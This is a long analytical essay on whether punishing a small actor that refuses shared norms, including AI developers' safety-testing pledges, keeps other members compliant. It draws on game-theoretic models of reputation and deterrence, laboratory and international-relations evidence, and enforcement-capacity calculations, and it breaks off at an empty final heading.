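# Whether sanctioning a small actor that refuses shared safety norms can sustain compliance by others

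## Why would anyone pay to punish an actor too small to matter?

States and companies often agree on rules that no higher authority can make all of them accept, so they have to decide how to treat those that refuse. Economists and lawyers have studied this decision for cartels, pollution laws and arms control, and it now arises for artificial intelligence. Suppose twenty AI developers agree to test their large models for dangerous abilities and hold back any that fail. Nineteen comply, but a small firm with few customers and modest computing power refuses. Its models are too weak to do much damage, while cutting it off from advanced chips would cost the others lost sales, legal fees and staff to watch for smuggling. If the punishment affected only the refuser's conduct, it would not be worth its cost, so the case for it depends on what the other nineteen do next. Twenty states with one small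 hold-out face the same choice.

Agreements roughly like this exist. In May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including China and the United Arab Emirates, signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more had signed by February 2025. According to the UK government's announcement, the companies agreed that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate.

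A norm is a rule about what the members of a group may, must or must not do, which social pressure and punishment help to keep in place. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it similarly. A refuser is an actor that declines to accept or follow a norm that most comparable actors follow. It is small if its refusal alone does little direct harm and it can do little harm to those who punish it. A country with one weak AI laboratory and a near-monopoly on some vital mineral would not be small, because it could harm its punishers by withholding the mineral. A sanction is a penalty that someone deliberately imposes because of the refusal, such as a fine, a trade ban or loss of access. The sanctioner (a state, regulator, firm or coalition) usually gives something up to impose it. A bystander complies for now, watches how the refuser fares, and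 may refuse later.

### Why one refusal might lead to others

The fear of further refusals comes from a simple game, the prisoner's dilemma. Two developers each choose whether to keep the safety condition or skip it. With the payoffs in the Nobel Prize's *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), each gets 2 if both keep it and 1 if both skip it. If only one skips, that one gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each does better by skipping whatever the other does, since 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 0, so both skip and get 1 when they could have had 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) explains that the same problem arises whenever defecting alone beats mutual cooperation, which beats mutual defection, which beats cooperating alone. Mutual skipping is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would do better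 by changing only its own.

The public goods game extends the problem to larger groups. Suppose twenty players each hold 10 units and can put them into a common pot, which is quadrupled and split equally among all twenty, whether or not they contributed. If everyone contributes, each ends with 40. If one holds back, it ends with 48 and the others with 38, a loss they could easily ignore. But every contributor would gain 8 by holding back too, however many have already done so, and if they all do, each ends with only 10.

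The result changes if the two developers face the same choice every year with no fixed end, because each can threaten to skip the condition from next year on if the other skips it now. Skipping then gains 1 this year (3 instead of 2) and loses 1 in every later year (1 instead of 2). A player that values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's gains nothing by skipping. In 1959 Robert Aumann proved a much more general result, a version of what game theorists call the folk theorem. When a game repeats endlessly, an equilibrium can deliver any feasible average payoffs that give each player at least what the others cannot stop it from getting. Self-interested actors can therefore sustain either compliance or non-compliance, and the theorem cannot be used to predict which one a group will reach.

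Cooperation is harder to sustain in a larger group. The Nobel Prize paper gives the example of firms that all charge the same high price and, if one undercuts, all drop to the competitive price for good. For the arrangement to hold, each firm must give next period's profit a weight of at least 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of firms, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.95 for twenty. Cooperation is also harder when members deal with each other infrequently or are slow to see what others have done. The price example also suggests why a large group wants a penalty aimed at one actor. If nineteen developers responded to a small developer's refusal by dropping their own safety tests, they would end the compliance they meant to protect.

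A targeted penalty also hurts the sanctioner, so the threat to impose it may not be credible. A threat is credible if carrying it out would serve the threatener's interest when the time came. Some Nash equilibria rest on threats that are not credible and survive only because no one defies them. Reinhard Selten's stricter concept, subgame perfection, rules out many of these equilibria by requiring that players would still want to follow their plans, including any plan to punish, after someone has deviated. The sanctioner's loss from punishing therefore matters for subgame perfection, though not for Nash equilibrium. A sanctioner that would lose 10 to prevent a harm of 1 has no credible threat against a small refuser unless it gains elsewhere. The most obvious gain is in the behavior of bystanders, who may infer from this case how the sanctioner would treat them. Reputation models formalize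 this idea.

### Two results and three routes

A sanction can change the later conduct of the actor punished, which is called specific deterrence, and it can also keep other actors compliant. Either effect can occur without the other. A refuser may pay its fine and carry on while the others take the warning, or it may give in so quietly that the others never hear of it. Specific deterrence is worth little when the actor is small, so counting how often targets give in is a poor measure of whether such sanctions are worthwhile.

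Bystanders may keep complying because they expect to be penalized themselves if they stop, an effect called general deterrence. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, describe the standard theory, which treats firms as "amoral calculators" that invest in compliance only when they fear penalties larger than its cost. Under this theory, each severe penalty acts as a threat to the whole industry. The article also gives reasons to doubt this. Executives may never hear of the case, or may think their own firm is too different from the punished one for the penalty to be relevant. A large developer that watches a coalition punish a tiny one has good reason to think it is too different.

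Other bystanders don't want to refuse and only fear that others will take advantage of them. The sanction reassures them that others do not profit from refusing. Thornton and colleagues cite Chester Bowles, who ran price controls in the United States during the Second World War. He estimated that 20 percent of people would obey any regulation, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the remaining 75 percent would comply as long as officials caught and punished the 5 percent. In a group of twenty, that means four members who comply regardless, one who refuses, and fifteen whose compliance depends on whether the refuser is punished. The figures are an administrator's rule of thumb and too rough to rely on, but it is plausible that a large share of people comply conditionally.

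The conditional members are playing a game of mutual distrust, not a prisoner's dilemma. The Nobel Prize paper includes such a game, in which each side gets 4 if both choose peace and 2 if both choose war, while a side that attacks a peaceful neighbour gets 3 and leaves the neighbour with 0. Peace is therefore the best reply to peace, and a player should choose it whenever it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same (at exactly two thirds, both choices are worth 2.67 on average). Such a player needs confidence in the others, and a penalty on the refuser can provide that confidence without frightening anyone.

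A sanction may also show publicly that the norm still holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to follow a norm if they believe both that others follow it and that others think it ought to be followed. An open refusal that draws no response puts the second belief in doubt. A response restores it, and may remind managers to check whether their own organisation still does what it promised. Bicchieri's theory concerns informal rules that nobody designed, so applying it to a negotiated safety condition is an inference, though a reasonable one.

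The penalty needed depends on how punishment sustains compliance. Deterrence requires a penalty larger than what a bystander would save by refusing, while reassurance requires only one that cancels the refuser's advantage. If punishment works as a public statement, a joint condemnation that costs almost nothing might be as effective as a trade ban.

### The break-even sum

Put numbers on the opening case. The sanction costs the sanctioner 10. The refuser's own harm is 1, and each of the 19 bystanders would do harm of 5 by refusing. If the sanction stops the refuser and lowers each bystander's chance of refusing by d, it prevents harm of 1 + (19 × 5 × d) on average. It pays when that sum is at least 10, so

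d ≥ (10 − 1) / 95 ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5 percentage points. If the refuser carries on regardless, the threshold is 10/95, about 10.5 points. Whether the target gives way moves the answer by a single point.

More bystanders lower the threshold, because the same cost buys influence over more actors. A higher cost raises it. With the harms unchanged, each bystander's chance of refusing must fall by at least this many percentage points:

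| Cost of the sanction | 5 bystanders | 19 bystanders | 50 bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 36 | 9.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 76 | 20 | 7.6 |

With one bystander and a cost of 10, the required fall is 180 points, which is impossible. Punishing a small refuser as an example to others makes sense when the audience is sizeable or sanctioning costs little.

A sanction cannot lower a member's chance of refusing below zero, which limits how much it can save. If each of the nineteen had only a 5 percent chance of refusing, the best possible sanction would save 4.75 from them and 1 from the refuser, well short of 10. A sanction is therefore not worth the expense when the norm is already secure. Members who would comply anyway add nothing to the savings, so if only Bowles's fifteen conditional members can be swayed, the threshold rises to 12 points.

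The sum also assumes that the sanctioner counts harm to the whole group. A single member that paid the full 10 but bore only one twentieth of the harm would lose money even if it stopped the refuser and prevented all nineteen bystanders from refusing. Members are therefore tempted to leave punishment to each other (second-order free riding).

A sanction could produce a fall of 9.5 points by raising the chance of punishment that bystanders perceive. A bystander moved by deterrence complies when the burden of complying is less than that chance times the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 20. A bystander that has seen the refuser go free may put its own chance of punishment at 20 percent, for an expected penalty of 4. After seeing the refuser punished, it may put the chance at 30 percent, for an expected penalty of 6. The sanction then changes the decisions only of bystanders whose burden of complying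 is between 4 and 6. Those with a lower burden would have complied anyway, and those with a higher one refuse in both cases. If each refusal does a harm of 5, at least two of the nineteen bystanders must be in that range for the sanction to be worthwhile.

The test gives the size of a penalty and its likelihood equal weight, since doubling either one doubles the product. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* offers some evidence that managers think this way. It gave hypothetical choices to environmental managers at businesses regulated under the US Clean Water Act and found them equally sensitive to increases in a fine's size and its likelihood. Their firms' past penalties and corporate culture, which the test leaves out, also mattered. Because the choices were hypothetical, they are weaker evidence than how managers act when facing real fines.

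### Refusing to join and breaking a promise

Others have different grounds for punishing an actor that breaks a norm it accepted and one that never accepted it, even if the two do the same harm. If a developer has signed a standard, others can hold it to its own commitment. They have no such claim on a developer that never signed, but they can still withhold things they control, such as chips, cloud services or a place in joint research. A fine, however, requires an authority with legal power over the developer.

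Companies could decline to sign the European Union's AI Pact, a voluntary pledge, but they could not opt out of the AI Act, the EU's binding law, in the same way. More than 100 companies signed the pact. The Independent's *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact* names Apple, Meta, Anthropic and TikTok among those that did not. These are not small actors, and they broke no promise by staying out. Meta said it was concentrating on complying with the Act and might join the pact later.

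Six companies signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* lists its four voluntary commitments: internal controls on models, a team to oversee them, outside assessment, and a board committee to receive the reports. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls in place a month after that. Failing to hire an auditor would break a signatory's word, but not that of a developer outside the six. None of the four commitments sets a penalty, even for a signatory. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the arrangement "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry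 to...* (2026).

Whether a group punishes refusal or only broken promises affects bystanders as well as targets. If it punishes only broken promises, a cautious firm can avoid any risk of a penalty by never signing. Punishing refusal removes that protection, but the sanctioner must then justify imposing a rule on an actor that never accepted it. Bystanders who find the justification weak may respect the norm less than they did before.

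## When does punishing the first refuser deter the next one?

Punishing a small refuser deters bystanders only if they have some reason to treat its case as a guide to their own. If they do, the sanctioner can gain a reputation for enforcement, which means that bystanders expect, from its past conduct, that it will punish the next refusal. Game theorists have studied such reputations mostly through a story about shops. Their first result was that these reputations would never form among fully informed, rational players.

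### Selten's twenty towns

In 1978 the German economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store with a branch in each of twenty towns. Each town has one potential competitor. The competitors decide one after another whether to open a shop, and everyone sees all the earlier moves. If a competitor enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, gives the payoffs:

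| Competitor | Chain | Competitor's payoff | Chain's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | Does nothing | 1 | 5 |
| Enters | Shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| Enters | Fights | 0 | 0 |

The chain wants the largest total payoff over all twenty towns. It faces the same strategic problem as a coalition defending a safety norm, though its aim is less admirable. In this analogy, the chain is the sanctioner, each competitor is a member of the group, entry is refusal and the price war is a sanction. A member that refuses gains 1 if the sanctioner tolerates it and loses 1 if the sanctioner punishes it. Each punishment lowers the sanctioner's payoff by 2, the difference between sharing and fighting.

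The obvious plan is for the chain to fight any competitor that enters in the first seventeen towns and share the market in the last three. If this keeps the first seventeen competitors out, the chain earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91, whereas sharing everywhere earns 40. Even if the first ten competitors entered and the chain fought them all before the next seven stayed out, it would earn 41, still slightly more than by sharing everywhere.

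Selten's argument against the plan starts in the last town. No later competitor is watching, so if competitor 20 enters, the chain shares and gets 2 rather than fighting and getting 0. Competitor 20 knows this and enters. In town 19, the chain could gain from fighting only by keeping competitor 20 out, but competitor 20 will enter whatever happens. The chain therefore shares in town 19 too, and competitor 19 can work this out and enters. The same reasoning applies to town 18 and so on back to town 1, so every competitor enters and the chain always shares. This is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning the only equilibrium that does not rest on an empty threat. Reasoning from the last move to the first is called backward induction.

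Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that, under this argument, a competitor that had watched the chain fight every previous entrant would still expect it to share the market next time. Selten himself thought deterrence was more plausible, and the conflict between the proof and that intuition became known as the chain-store paradox.

The proof needs a very strong assumption. Every competitor must know that fighting costs the chain money, know that all the others know it, and so on without end, which game theorists call common knowledge. Rosenthal doubted that people rely on each other's rationality to this extent. He asked acquaintances to choose between a sure sum and a gamble on an anonymous stranger, known to be very sensible. The stranger would choose either $1 million for the acquaintance and $1 for himself or nothing for both. Most said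 they would accept a sure sum of less than a million, although a stranger who preferred any money to none would always choose the first option. A competitor with similar doubts about the chain has less to gain by entering. Rosenthal argued that in a long game such doubts can compound until most competitors stay out.

### How a small doubt restores deterrence

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) builds the doubt into the game. Competitors think there is a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it prefers to fight and so fights every entrant. A "weak" chain has Selten's payoffs and loses by fighting, but it can imitate a strong one. The chain knows which type it is, while competitors can judge only from its actions.

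Suppose a member gets 0 for complying, b for a refusal the sanctioner tolerates, and b − 1 for one it punishes, with b between 0 and 1. The sanctioner gets a (more than 1) when a member complies and 0 when it tolerates a refusal. A weak sanctioner gets −1 for punishing one. On this scale, Selten's payoffs become b = 0.5 and a = 1.5.

The last member's expected payoff from refusing is b minus the chance of punishment, so it complies if that chance is above b. A weak sanctioner has no reason to punish the last refuser, so the last member complies only if p, the probability it assigns to the sanctioner being strong, is above b.

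With two members left, a weak sanctioner can gain by bluffing. Suppose p is below b. If a weak sanctioner always punished, the last member would learn nothing from a punishment and would refuse anyway. If it never punished, a punishment would prove strength, so a bluff would always work. In equilibrium it therefore punishes just often enough that a punishment raises the last member's belief to exactly b, where that member is indifferent between complying and refusing. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, the belief after a punishment is p divided by the overall chance of punishment, so that chance must be p/b. The member second from the end complies if p/b is above b, which means p is above b².

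Each extra member multiplies the threshold by b again. With n members left, including the one now deciding, that member complies if

p > bⁿ.

For b = 0.5 and ten members left, the threshold is 1/1024. If that member believes there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the sanctioner likes to punish, the member will comply, even though the sanctioner almost certainly loses by punishing.

The threshold depends heavily on b, which measures how tempting refusal is compared with how much punishment hurts. At b = 0.5 a tolerated refuser gains as much as a punished one loses. At 0.8 it gains four times as much, and at 0.9 nine times. The belief needed to keep the next member compliant is then:

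| Members left | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 0.012 | 0.12 |

When the penalty is severe and many members remain, punishing the first refuser can deter the next one even if bystanders see only a tiny chance that the sanctioner is strong. Milder penalties require a higher chance, about one in eight at b = 0.9 even with twenty members left. With only three left, both of the milder cases require bystanders to think the sanctioner is more likely than not to be strong.

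Kreps and Wilson work through an example with b = 0.5 and an initial belief of 0.1 that the sanctioner is strong. In a group of twenty, the first seventeen members comply because the belief exceeds their thresholds, which rise to only 0.0625 for the seventeenth. The eighteenth refuses because its threshold is 0.125. A weak sanctioner punishes that refusal with probability one third and otherwise gives in. If it punishes, the belief rises to 0.25 and the nineteenth member is indifferent. If that member also refuses and the sanctioner punishes again, the belief rises to 0.5. A strong sanctioner never gives in, so giving in once reduces the belief to zero and every later member refuses.

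Deterrence fails near the end because a sanctioner's reputation is useful only for preventing future refusals. A weak sanctioner that gives in while many members are left would lose a long run of compliance. When only two or three are left, it has little compliance to lose by giving in, and the members know this. The same problem arises when an agreement has a fixed expiry date or an official is about to leave office, and it gets worse as the date approaches.

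Impatience has a similar effect. If the sanctioner values the next round at less than 1/(a + 1) of the present one, a weak sanctioner gives in at the first refusal, and bystanders comply only if their belief is already above b. With Selten's payoffs, the cut-off is 0.4. A body that faces refusals years apart, or that worries mainly about this year's budget, might fall below it.

Milgrom and Roberts reach similar conclusions from different assumptions. In their model, the chain loses money in every price war, but competitors think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of always fighting, and another small chance that its rule is always to share the market. Chains also differ in how much a fight costs them. If a chain would fight when a given number of markets are still open to entry, it would also fight when more are open, so a longer horizon makes sanctioners with higher costs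 willing to punish. Some competitors have such poor alternatives that they enter even when they are sure of a fight.

Their result also puts a ceiling on what a sanctioner should pay. Suppose the horizon is endless and one punishment convinces everyone that the sanctioner will always punish. Let s be the share of later members whom certain punishment would deter, and r the weight the sanctioner gives to the next round relative to this one. Measured against the gain from one member's compliance, each punishment is worth at most

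rs / (1 − rs).

With r = 0.9 and s = 0.9, the ceiling is about 4.3. If only half of the later members respond to a penalty they are certain to face, the ceiling falls to about 0.8. The sanctioner loses the compliance of members who will refuse anyway and has to keep using resources to punish them.

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, punishment can deter later competitors even if the first target does not give way. The chain only needs to make an entrant's return usually fall below what it could have earned elsewhere, because later competitors care about that return, not whether the entrant closes its shop. Milgrom and Roberts mention shipping companies that used "fighting ships" to undercut new rivals in the early twentieth century, but concede that it is hard to tell whether the companies meant to deter others.

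They also show that, as the doubts shrink to zero, the chance that the threat deters entry stays above some fixed level while the chance of an actual price war goes to zero. Successful deterrence would therefore leave few punishments to study. Actors deterred by the threat are never sanctioned, and this selection effect makes records of past sanctions a poor guide to how well threats work.

### How much the models prove

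Kreps and Wilson acknowledged that their results depend heavily on the doubt they chose. They suspected, but did not formally prove, that an analyst could get any result by picking the right small doubt, and they noted that game theory doesn't help in picking it. In their model, a reputation is also very fragile, which is part of what makes it valuable.

For punishment to deter, bystanders must also read it as a sign of strength. Kreps and Wilson give an example in which a chain store faces two competitors in turn, and the second takes fighting as a sign of weakness. It enters if the chain fought the first competitor and stays out if the chain shared the market. Even a strong chain then does better by sharing with the first competitor, so no fight occurs that might correct this belief. Kreps and Wilson exclude this case by assuming that fighting never makes the chain seem less likely to be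 strong. The assumption is sensible, but it would fail if bystanders thought that only an insecure sanctioner bothers with small targets.

Punishment can deter with even less doubt than the basic model requires. Every member might know that the sanctioner loses by punishing, but be unsure whether the others know it. The sanctioner may then punish to impress those others, so each member has reason to fear punishment. Kreps and Wilson credit this point to Milgrom. Selten's proof looks like a special case as a result, since real groups seldom have common knowledge of how much the sanctioner loses by punishing.

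Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, tried to restore deterrence without assuming that the chain might be odd. He argued that the chain can choose its response before it knows whether a competitor will enter, because the response takes effect only if one does. The competitor then moves without knowing what the chain has chosen. It becomes a defensible equilibrium for the competitor to stay out because it expects a fight, as well as for it to enter and the chain to share the market. Experience can help players settle on one of these equilibria. If the chain fights the first seven entrants and this keeps competitors 8 to 16 out, it has already earned 45, more than the 40 from sharing in all twenty towns. A competitor can reasonably take such a chain to be both rational and dangerous. But Trockel's model only allows for deterrence and does not predict it, because entry and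 sharing is still an equilibrium too.

### What a small target reveals

In these models, all targets are equally hard to punish. A small refuser is easy to punish because it can do little harm in return, and this changes what bystanders can learn from how the sanctioner treats it. Suppose bystanders think there is a 0.3 chance that the sanctioner is resolute. A resolute sanctioner always punishes. An irresolute one punishes an easy target with probability 0.9, because it risks little and looks good by doing so, but punishes a hard target with probability only 0.2.

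When the sanctioner punishes the cheap target, the belief that it is resolute becomes

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.32.

When it punishes a costly target, the belief becomes

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.68.

When it spares the cheap target, the belief drops to zero, because a resolute sanctioner would never have done so. A bystander weighing its burden of complying against the chance of a penalty needs one more step, from the belief to the chance that the sanctioner would punish a refuser like itself:

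| What bystanders have seen | Belief that the sanctioner is resolute | Chance it punishes a costly refuser next | Chance it punishes a cheap refuser next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| It punishes a cheap refuser | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| It punishes a costly refuser | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| It spares a cheap refuser | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Punishing a small actor therefore preserves credibility more than it builds it. The sanction raises a large bystander's estimate only from 0.44 to 0.46, but sparing the small actor would have lowered it to 0.20. The right measure of the sanction's value is the 26-point gap between these two outcomes. A researcher who surveyed bystanders before and after the sanction would find almost no change and might wrongly conclude that it had achieved nothing.

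Repeatedly punishing targets does not help much if the sanctioner loses little each time. It would have to punish sixteen such targets in a row to gain as much credibility as it would from punishing one target at a large loss to itself. Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium is an extreme case of this. Early in a long game, even a weak sanctioner would punish any refusal, so punishing one does not change others' belief that the sanctioner may be strong, while giving in destroys that belief.

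In this example, small bystanders expect punishment almost regardless of what happened to the first refuser, because even an irresolute sanctioner can punish them without much harm to itself. The sanctioner's treatment of the small refuser matters most to bystanders whose punishment would hurt the sanctioner more, but they are also the most likely to dismiss the small refuser's case as irrelevant to them.

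The drop to zero comes entirely from the assumption that a resolute sanctioner never overlooks anyone. If it overlooks 5 percent of small refusers, sparing one lowers the belief to about 0.18, which is still a considerable drop. If a resolute sanctioner is as likely as an irresolute one to overlook a small refuser, bystanders learn nothing about its resolve from whether it punishes one.

Punishing a small actor could also make the sanctioner look less resolute. Suppose a resolute sanctioner is confident enough to ignore half of all trivial refusals, while an irresolute one punishes 90 percent of them to look tough. Bystanders would then treat a sanction as bluster, so punishing the small actor lowers their belief that the sanctioner is resolute to 0.19, while sparing it raises that belief to 0.68. Punishment could well backfire in this way for a coalition that hurried to penalise a tiny developer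 while a large one ignored the same rule.

The positive signal is weak because, in this example, even an irresolute sanctioner punishes small targets with probability 0.9. If that probability were 0.5, punishing one would raise the belief that the sanctioner is resolute to 0.46. The signal is therefore stronger when punishing even a small target requires some real sacrifice, such as losing a contract or quarrelling with an ally. Bystanders must also hear about the case, know roughly what the sanctioner gave up, and believe that resolve is a lasting trait that would shape how the sanctioner treats them too. Political scientists have argued about this last assumption for decades.

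### Price wars in the laboratory

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, had people play the chain-store game for eight periods, with one participant as the monopolist against a series of different entrants. In any single period, weak monopolists earned the most by giving in, while strong ones earned the most by fighting. The experimenters put strong monopolists in some sessions but not others.

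Weak monopolists often fought all entrants in the early periods, in both kinds of session. Selten's induction rules this out, and Kreps and Wilson's model allows it only if entrants suspect that some monopolists are strong. When the experimenters planted no strong types, participants may have suspected that some existed anyway, or they may not have reasoned backwards from the last period. Jung and colleagues rejected several of the more detailed predictions of the Kreps–Wilson model and found departures from broader models of the same family. The experiment is good evidence that people punish early to protect their later position, but much weaker evidence for the exact threshold bⁿ.

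Bruttel and Glöckner (2017), writing about predatory pricing, think the extreme simplicity of the players' choices severely limits what we can learn about real markets from the experiment. Real sanctioners can choose among many penalties of different severity and can present a weak response as a strong one. Selten's game also makes every entrant equally costly to fight, so it cannot show whether attacking a small entrant would impress bystanders.

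### Separatists and sanction threats

Wilson, in *Deterrence in Oligopolistic Competition*, calls the economic theory of deterrence a "partial analogy" for military and political conflict. Governments facing separatist movements are in a similar position to the chain store, since a state with many ethnic groups may expect one demand for autonomy after another. Barbara Walter's *Building Reputation* (2006) found that governments were less likely to accommodate a separatist movement when the country had more ethnic groups that might make demands later. The models imply this, because a reputation is more valuable when there are more possible challengers. In other work from the same year, Walter reported that groups were more likely to seek self-determination if their government had already made concessions to another group.

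Erika Forsberg (2013), in *Do Ethnic Dominoes Fall?*, tested the fear behind such policies and found little sign that territorial concessions to one group set off new separatist conflicts. This conflicts with Walter's finding about accommodation less than it seems to, because Walter's finding shows how governments behave, and a government may fight to protect its reputation even if it is wrong about the danger. Governments may also make concessions mainly where they expect no one else to follow, which would make the concessions on record look safer than those governments refused to make. Even so, Forsberg's result is a reason not to assume that one unpunished refusal will lead the rest to refuse. Separatist wars are also extremely expensive to fight, so they resemble the costly target in the example more than the cheap one.

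In *Sending a Message*, Timothy Peterson (2013) examined economic sanctions more directly, testing whether the United States' treatment of one defiant target affected how the next responded to a threat of sanctions. Targets were less likely to yield when the United States had recently backed down from a threat against another target, which supports the idea that sparing a refuser damages credibility. However, the states in his study were already under threat and deciding whether to give in, while a bystander is deciding whether to refuse in the first place. A loss of credibility might encourage a target that has already refused to hold out, but be too small to make a bystander refuse. The history of nuclear sanctions offers a closer test of what bystanders do.

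### Do observers judge by the past?

In *Reputation and International Politics*, Jonathan Mercer (1996) argued that observers attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they like to circumstances. They therefore conclude that an adversary that stands firm is resolute, but that one that backs down had no choice and will stand firm next time. On this view, an adversary can gain a reputation for resolve but rarely one for lacking it, which is the reverse of the Bayesian example.

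The pattern reverses for allies. Observers want an ally to stand firm, so they attribute its firmness to circumstances and its retreats to character. Applied to a shared norm, Mercer's argument implies that bystanders will draw different lessons from the same lapse. A member hoping to refuse would welcome the sanctioner's failure to act and dismiss it as a special case, while a member that wants the norm upheld would see it as weakness. Sparing a small refuser would therefore do more damage among willing members, who need reassurance, than among those tempted to refuse. This extension is conjecture, because Mercer built his theory on diplomatic crises before the First World War.

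Daryl Press is more sceptical. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), he argued that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by whether the other side has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. He found from records that past retreats counted for little when German leaders assessed Britain and France before the Second World War, and when American and British leaders assessed the Soviet Union during the Berlin and Cuba crises. If Press is right, a large bystander would consider what the sanctioner could do to it now and what the sanctioner would lose by doing it, and would give little weight to how a small refuser was treated some years earlier.

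Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, replied with a statistical study of disputes between states. Countries that had backed down in the past were more likely to face new challenges. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also objected to drawing conclusions from what leaders wrote during crises. Here too there is a selection effect, because if a reputation for firmness works, it prevents many crises, and those that still occur are poor evidence of its effects. Observers also often infer a state's interests from its past actions, so a leader who writes only about interests may still be relying on the past.

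Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo have the stronger case on whether reputation matters at all, because their method accounts for challenges that never happened as well as those that did. Press's argument holds up better when the target is small. Bystanders can see that a sanctioner loses little by overlooking a tiny refuser, so they may learn little about what it would do when more was at stake. Backing down in a dispute also means abandoning a public position, which a sanctioner that never threatened the small refuser has not done. A coalition that has promised to penalise every refusal therefore risks more by sparing a small refuser than one that has made no such promise.

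## How can a group that finds punishing costly still hold its members to a norm?

In reputation models, the sanctioner can always punish the next refuser if it wants to. A real coalition may be unable to, because its staff can prepare only so many cases a year, or unwilling to, because each member would rather others bore the burden. Either problem can undo a norm that every member would like to keep.

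### When refusals outnumber penalties

Suppose a group has ten members, and each gains 2 per period by refusing the norm. The group can penalize only one member per period, by 10, and if several refuse it picks one of them at random. A member that refuses alone is certain to lose 10. If all ten refuse, each has a one-in-ten chance of the penalty, so its expected loss is 1, which is less than the 2 it gains.

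| Members refusing | Expected penalty for each | Net gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −8 |
| 2 | 5 | −3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

Universal compliance and universal refusal are both stable, since nobody gains by being the only one to refuse or the only one to comply. The tipping point is five refusers, because a sixth member then gains by joining them. After that, there are too many refusers for a fixed capacity to punish to deter any of them, a state called enforcement swamping.

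Tax authorities face the same problem. Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2020), in *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity*, note that the US Internal Revenue Service can audit fewer than 1 percent of returns a year and that its penalty for negligently under-reporting income is 20 percent of the unpaid tax. Very large fines could make up for rare audits, but the law limits their size.

A group with more capacity to punish can end up punishing less. With two penalties per period, ten refusers would each expect to lose 2 and just break even. With three, they would each expect to lose 3, so all ten would comply and the group would punish nobody. It could then go back to one penalty per period, because one is enough to deter a lone refuser. The swamped group, by contrast, imposes a penalty every period and gets no compliance. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) similarly concluded in *The dynamics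 of deterrence* that if potential offenders are deterrable enough, a higher chance of punishment can tip a population from high to low offending and leave less punishment to administer.

### Why a small refusal takes up as much room as a large one

In this calculation, a refuser's effect depends on how much its presence reduces everyone else's chance of being picked, not on the harm it does. If one small member refuses permanently, the next to refuse expects to lose 5 instead of 10, and the group reaches its tipping point after four more refusals instead of five.

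The loss of margin is more serious if members sometimes lapse for their own reasons, such as a change of management or a bad year. Suppose each of the others independently has a one-in-five chance of lapsing in any period. The group is in danger when six or more refuse at once, because they are then all better off refusing.

| Permanent refusers | Chance that six or more refuse in a given period |
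|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 5.6% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 34% |

One permanent refuser roughly triples the danger, even if it does little harm itself. This would be a reason to stop the first refusal early even if the sanctioner's behaviour revealed nothing about its resolve.

The argument assumes that a case against a small actor takes as much capacity as a case against a large one. Investigating a small developer with obscure suppliers may take as many months as investigating a famous one. But if the small case takes a tenth of the effort, it barely reduces the group's capacity for other cases. The group could also exempt the small refuser and reserve its penalty for the others, which would avoid diluting the penalty but would openly allow one member to benefit from refusing.

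Timing also matters in a two-person version of the problem that Mark Kleiman gives in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009). Complying with a rule would cost Al and Bob $10 each, the penalty for violating it is $15, and the authority can punish only one of them per round. Al decides first. If he violates, Bob can also violate with an even chance of being punished. Bob's expected cost is then $7.50, less than the $10 cost of complying, so he violates. Al expects this, and because Bob's violation halves his own risk of punishment, Al violates too.

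The ten-member group unravels in the same way if its members decide in turn and the group picks its target only after the last decision. The tenth member refuses if at least five others already have, the ninth if at least four have, and so on back to the fifth, which refuses even if nobody has done so yet. All ten therefore refuse, each expecting later refusals to protect it. Universal compliance, which was stable when they decided simultaneously, is no longer an equilibrium. If the group instead penalises the first refuser before the second decides, the first is certain to lose 10 and so has no reason to refuse. A coalition that takes two years to agree on a sanction gives other members time to join the refuser.

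### Announcing who comes first

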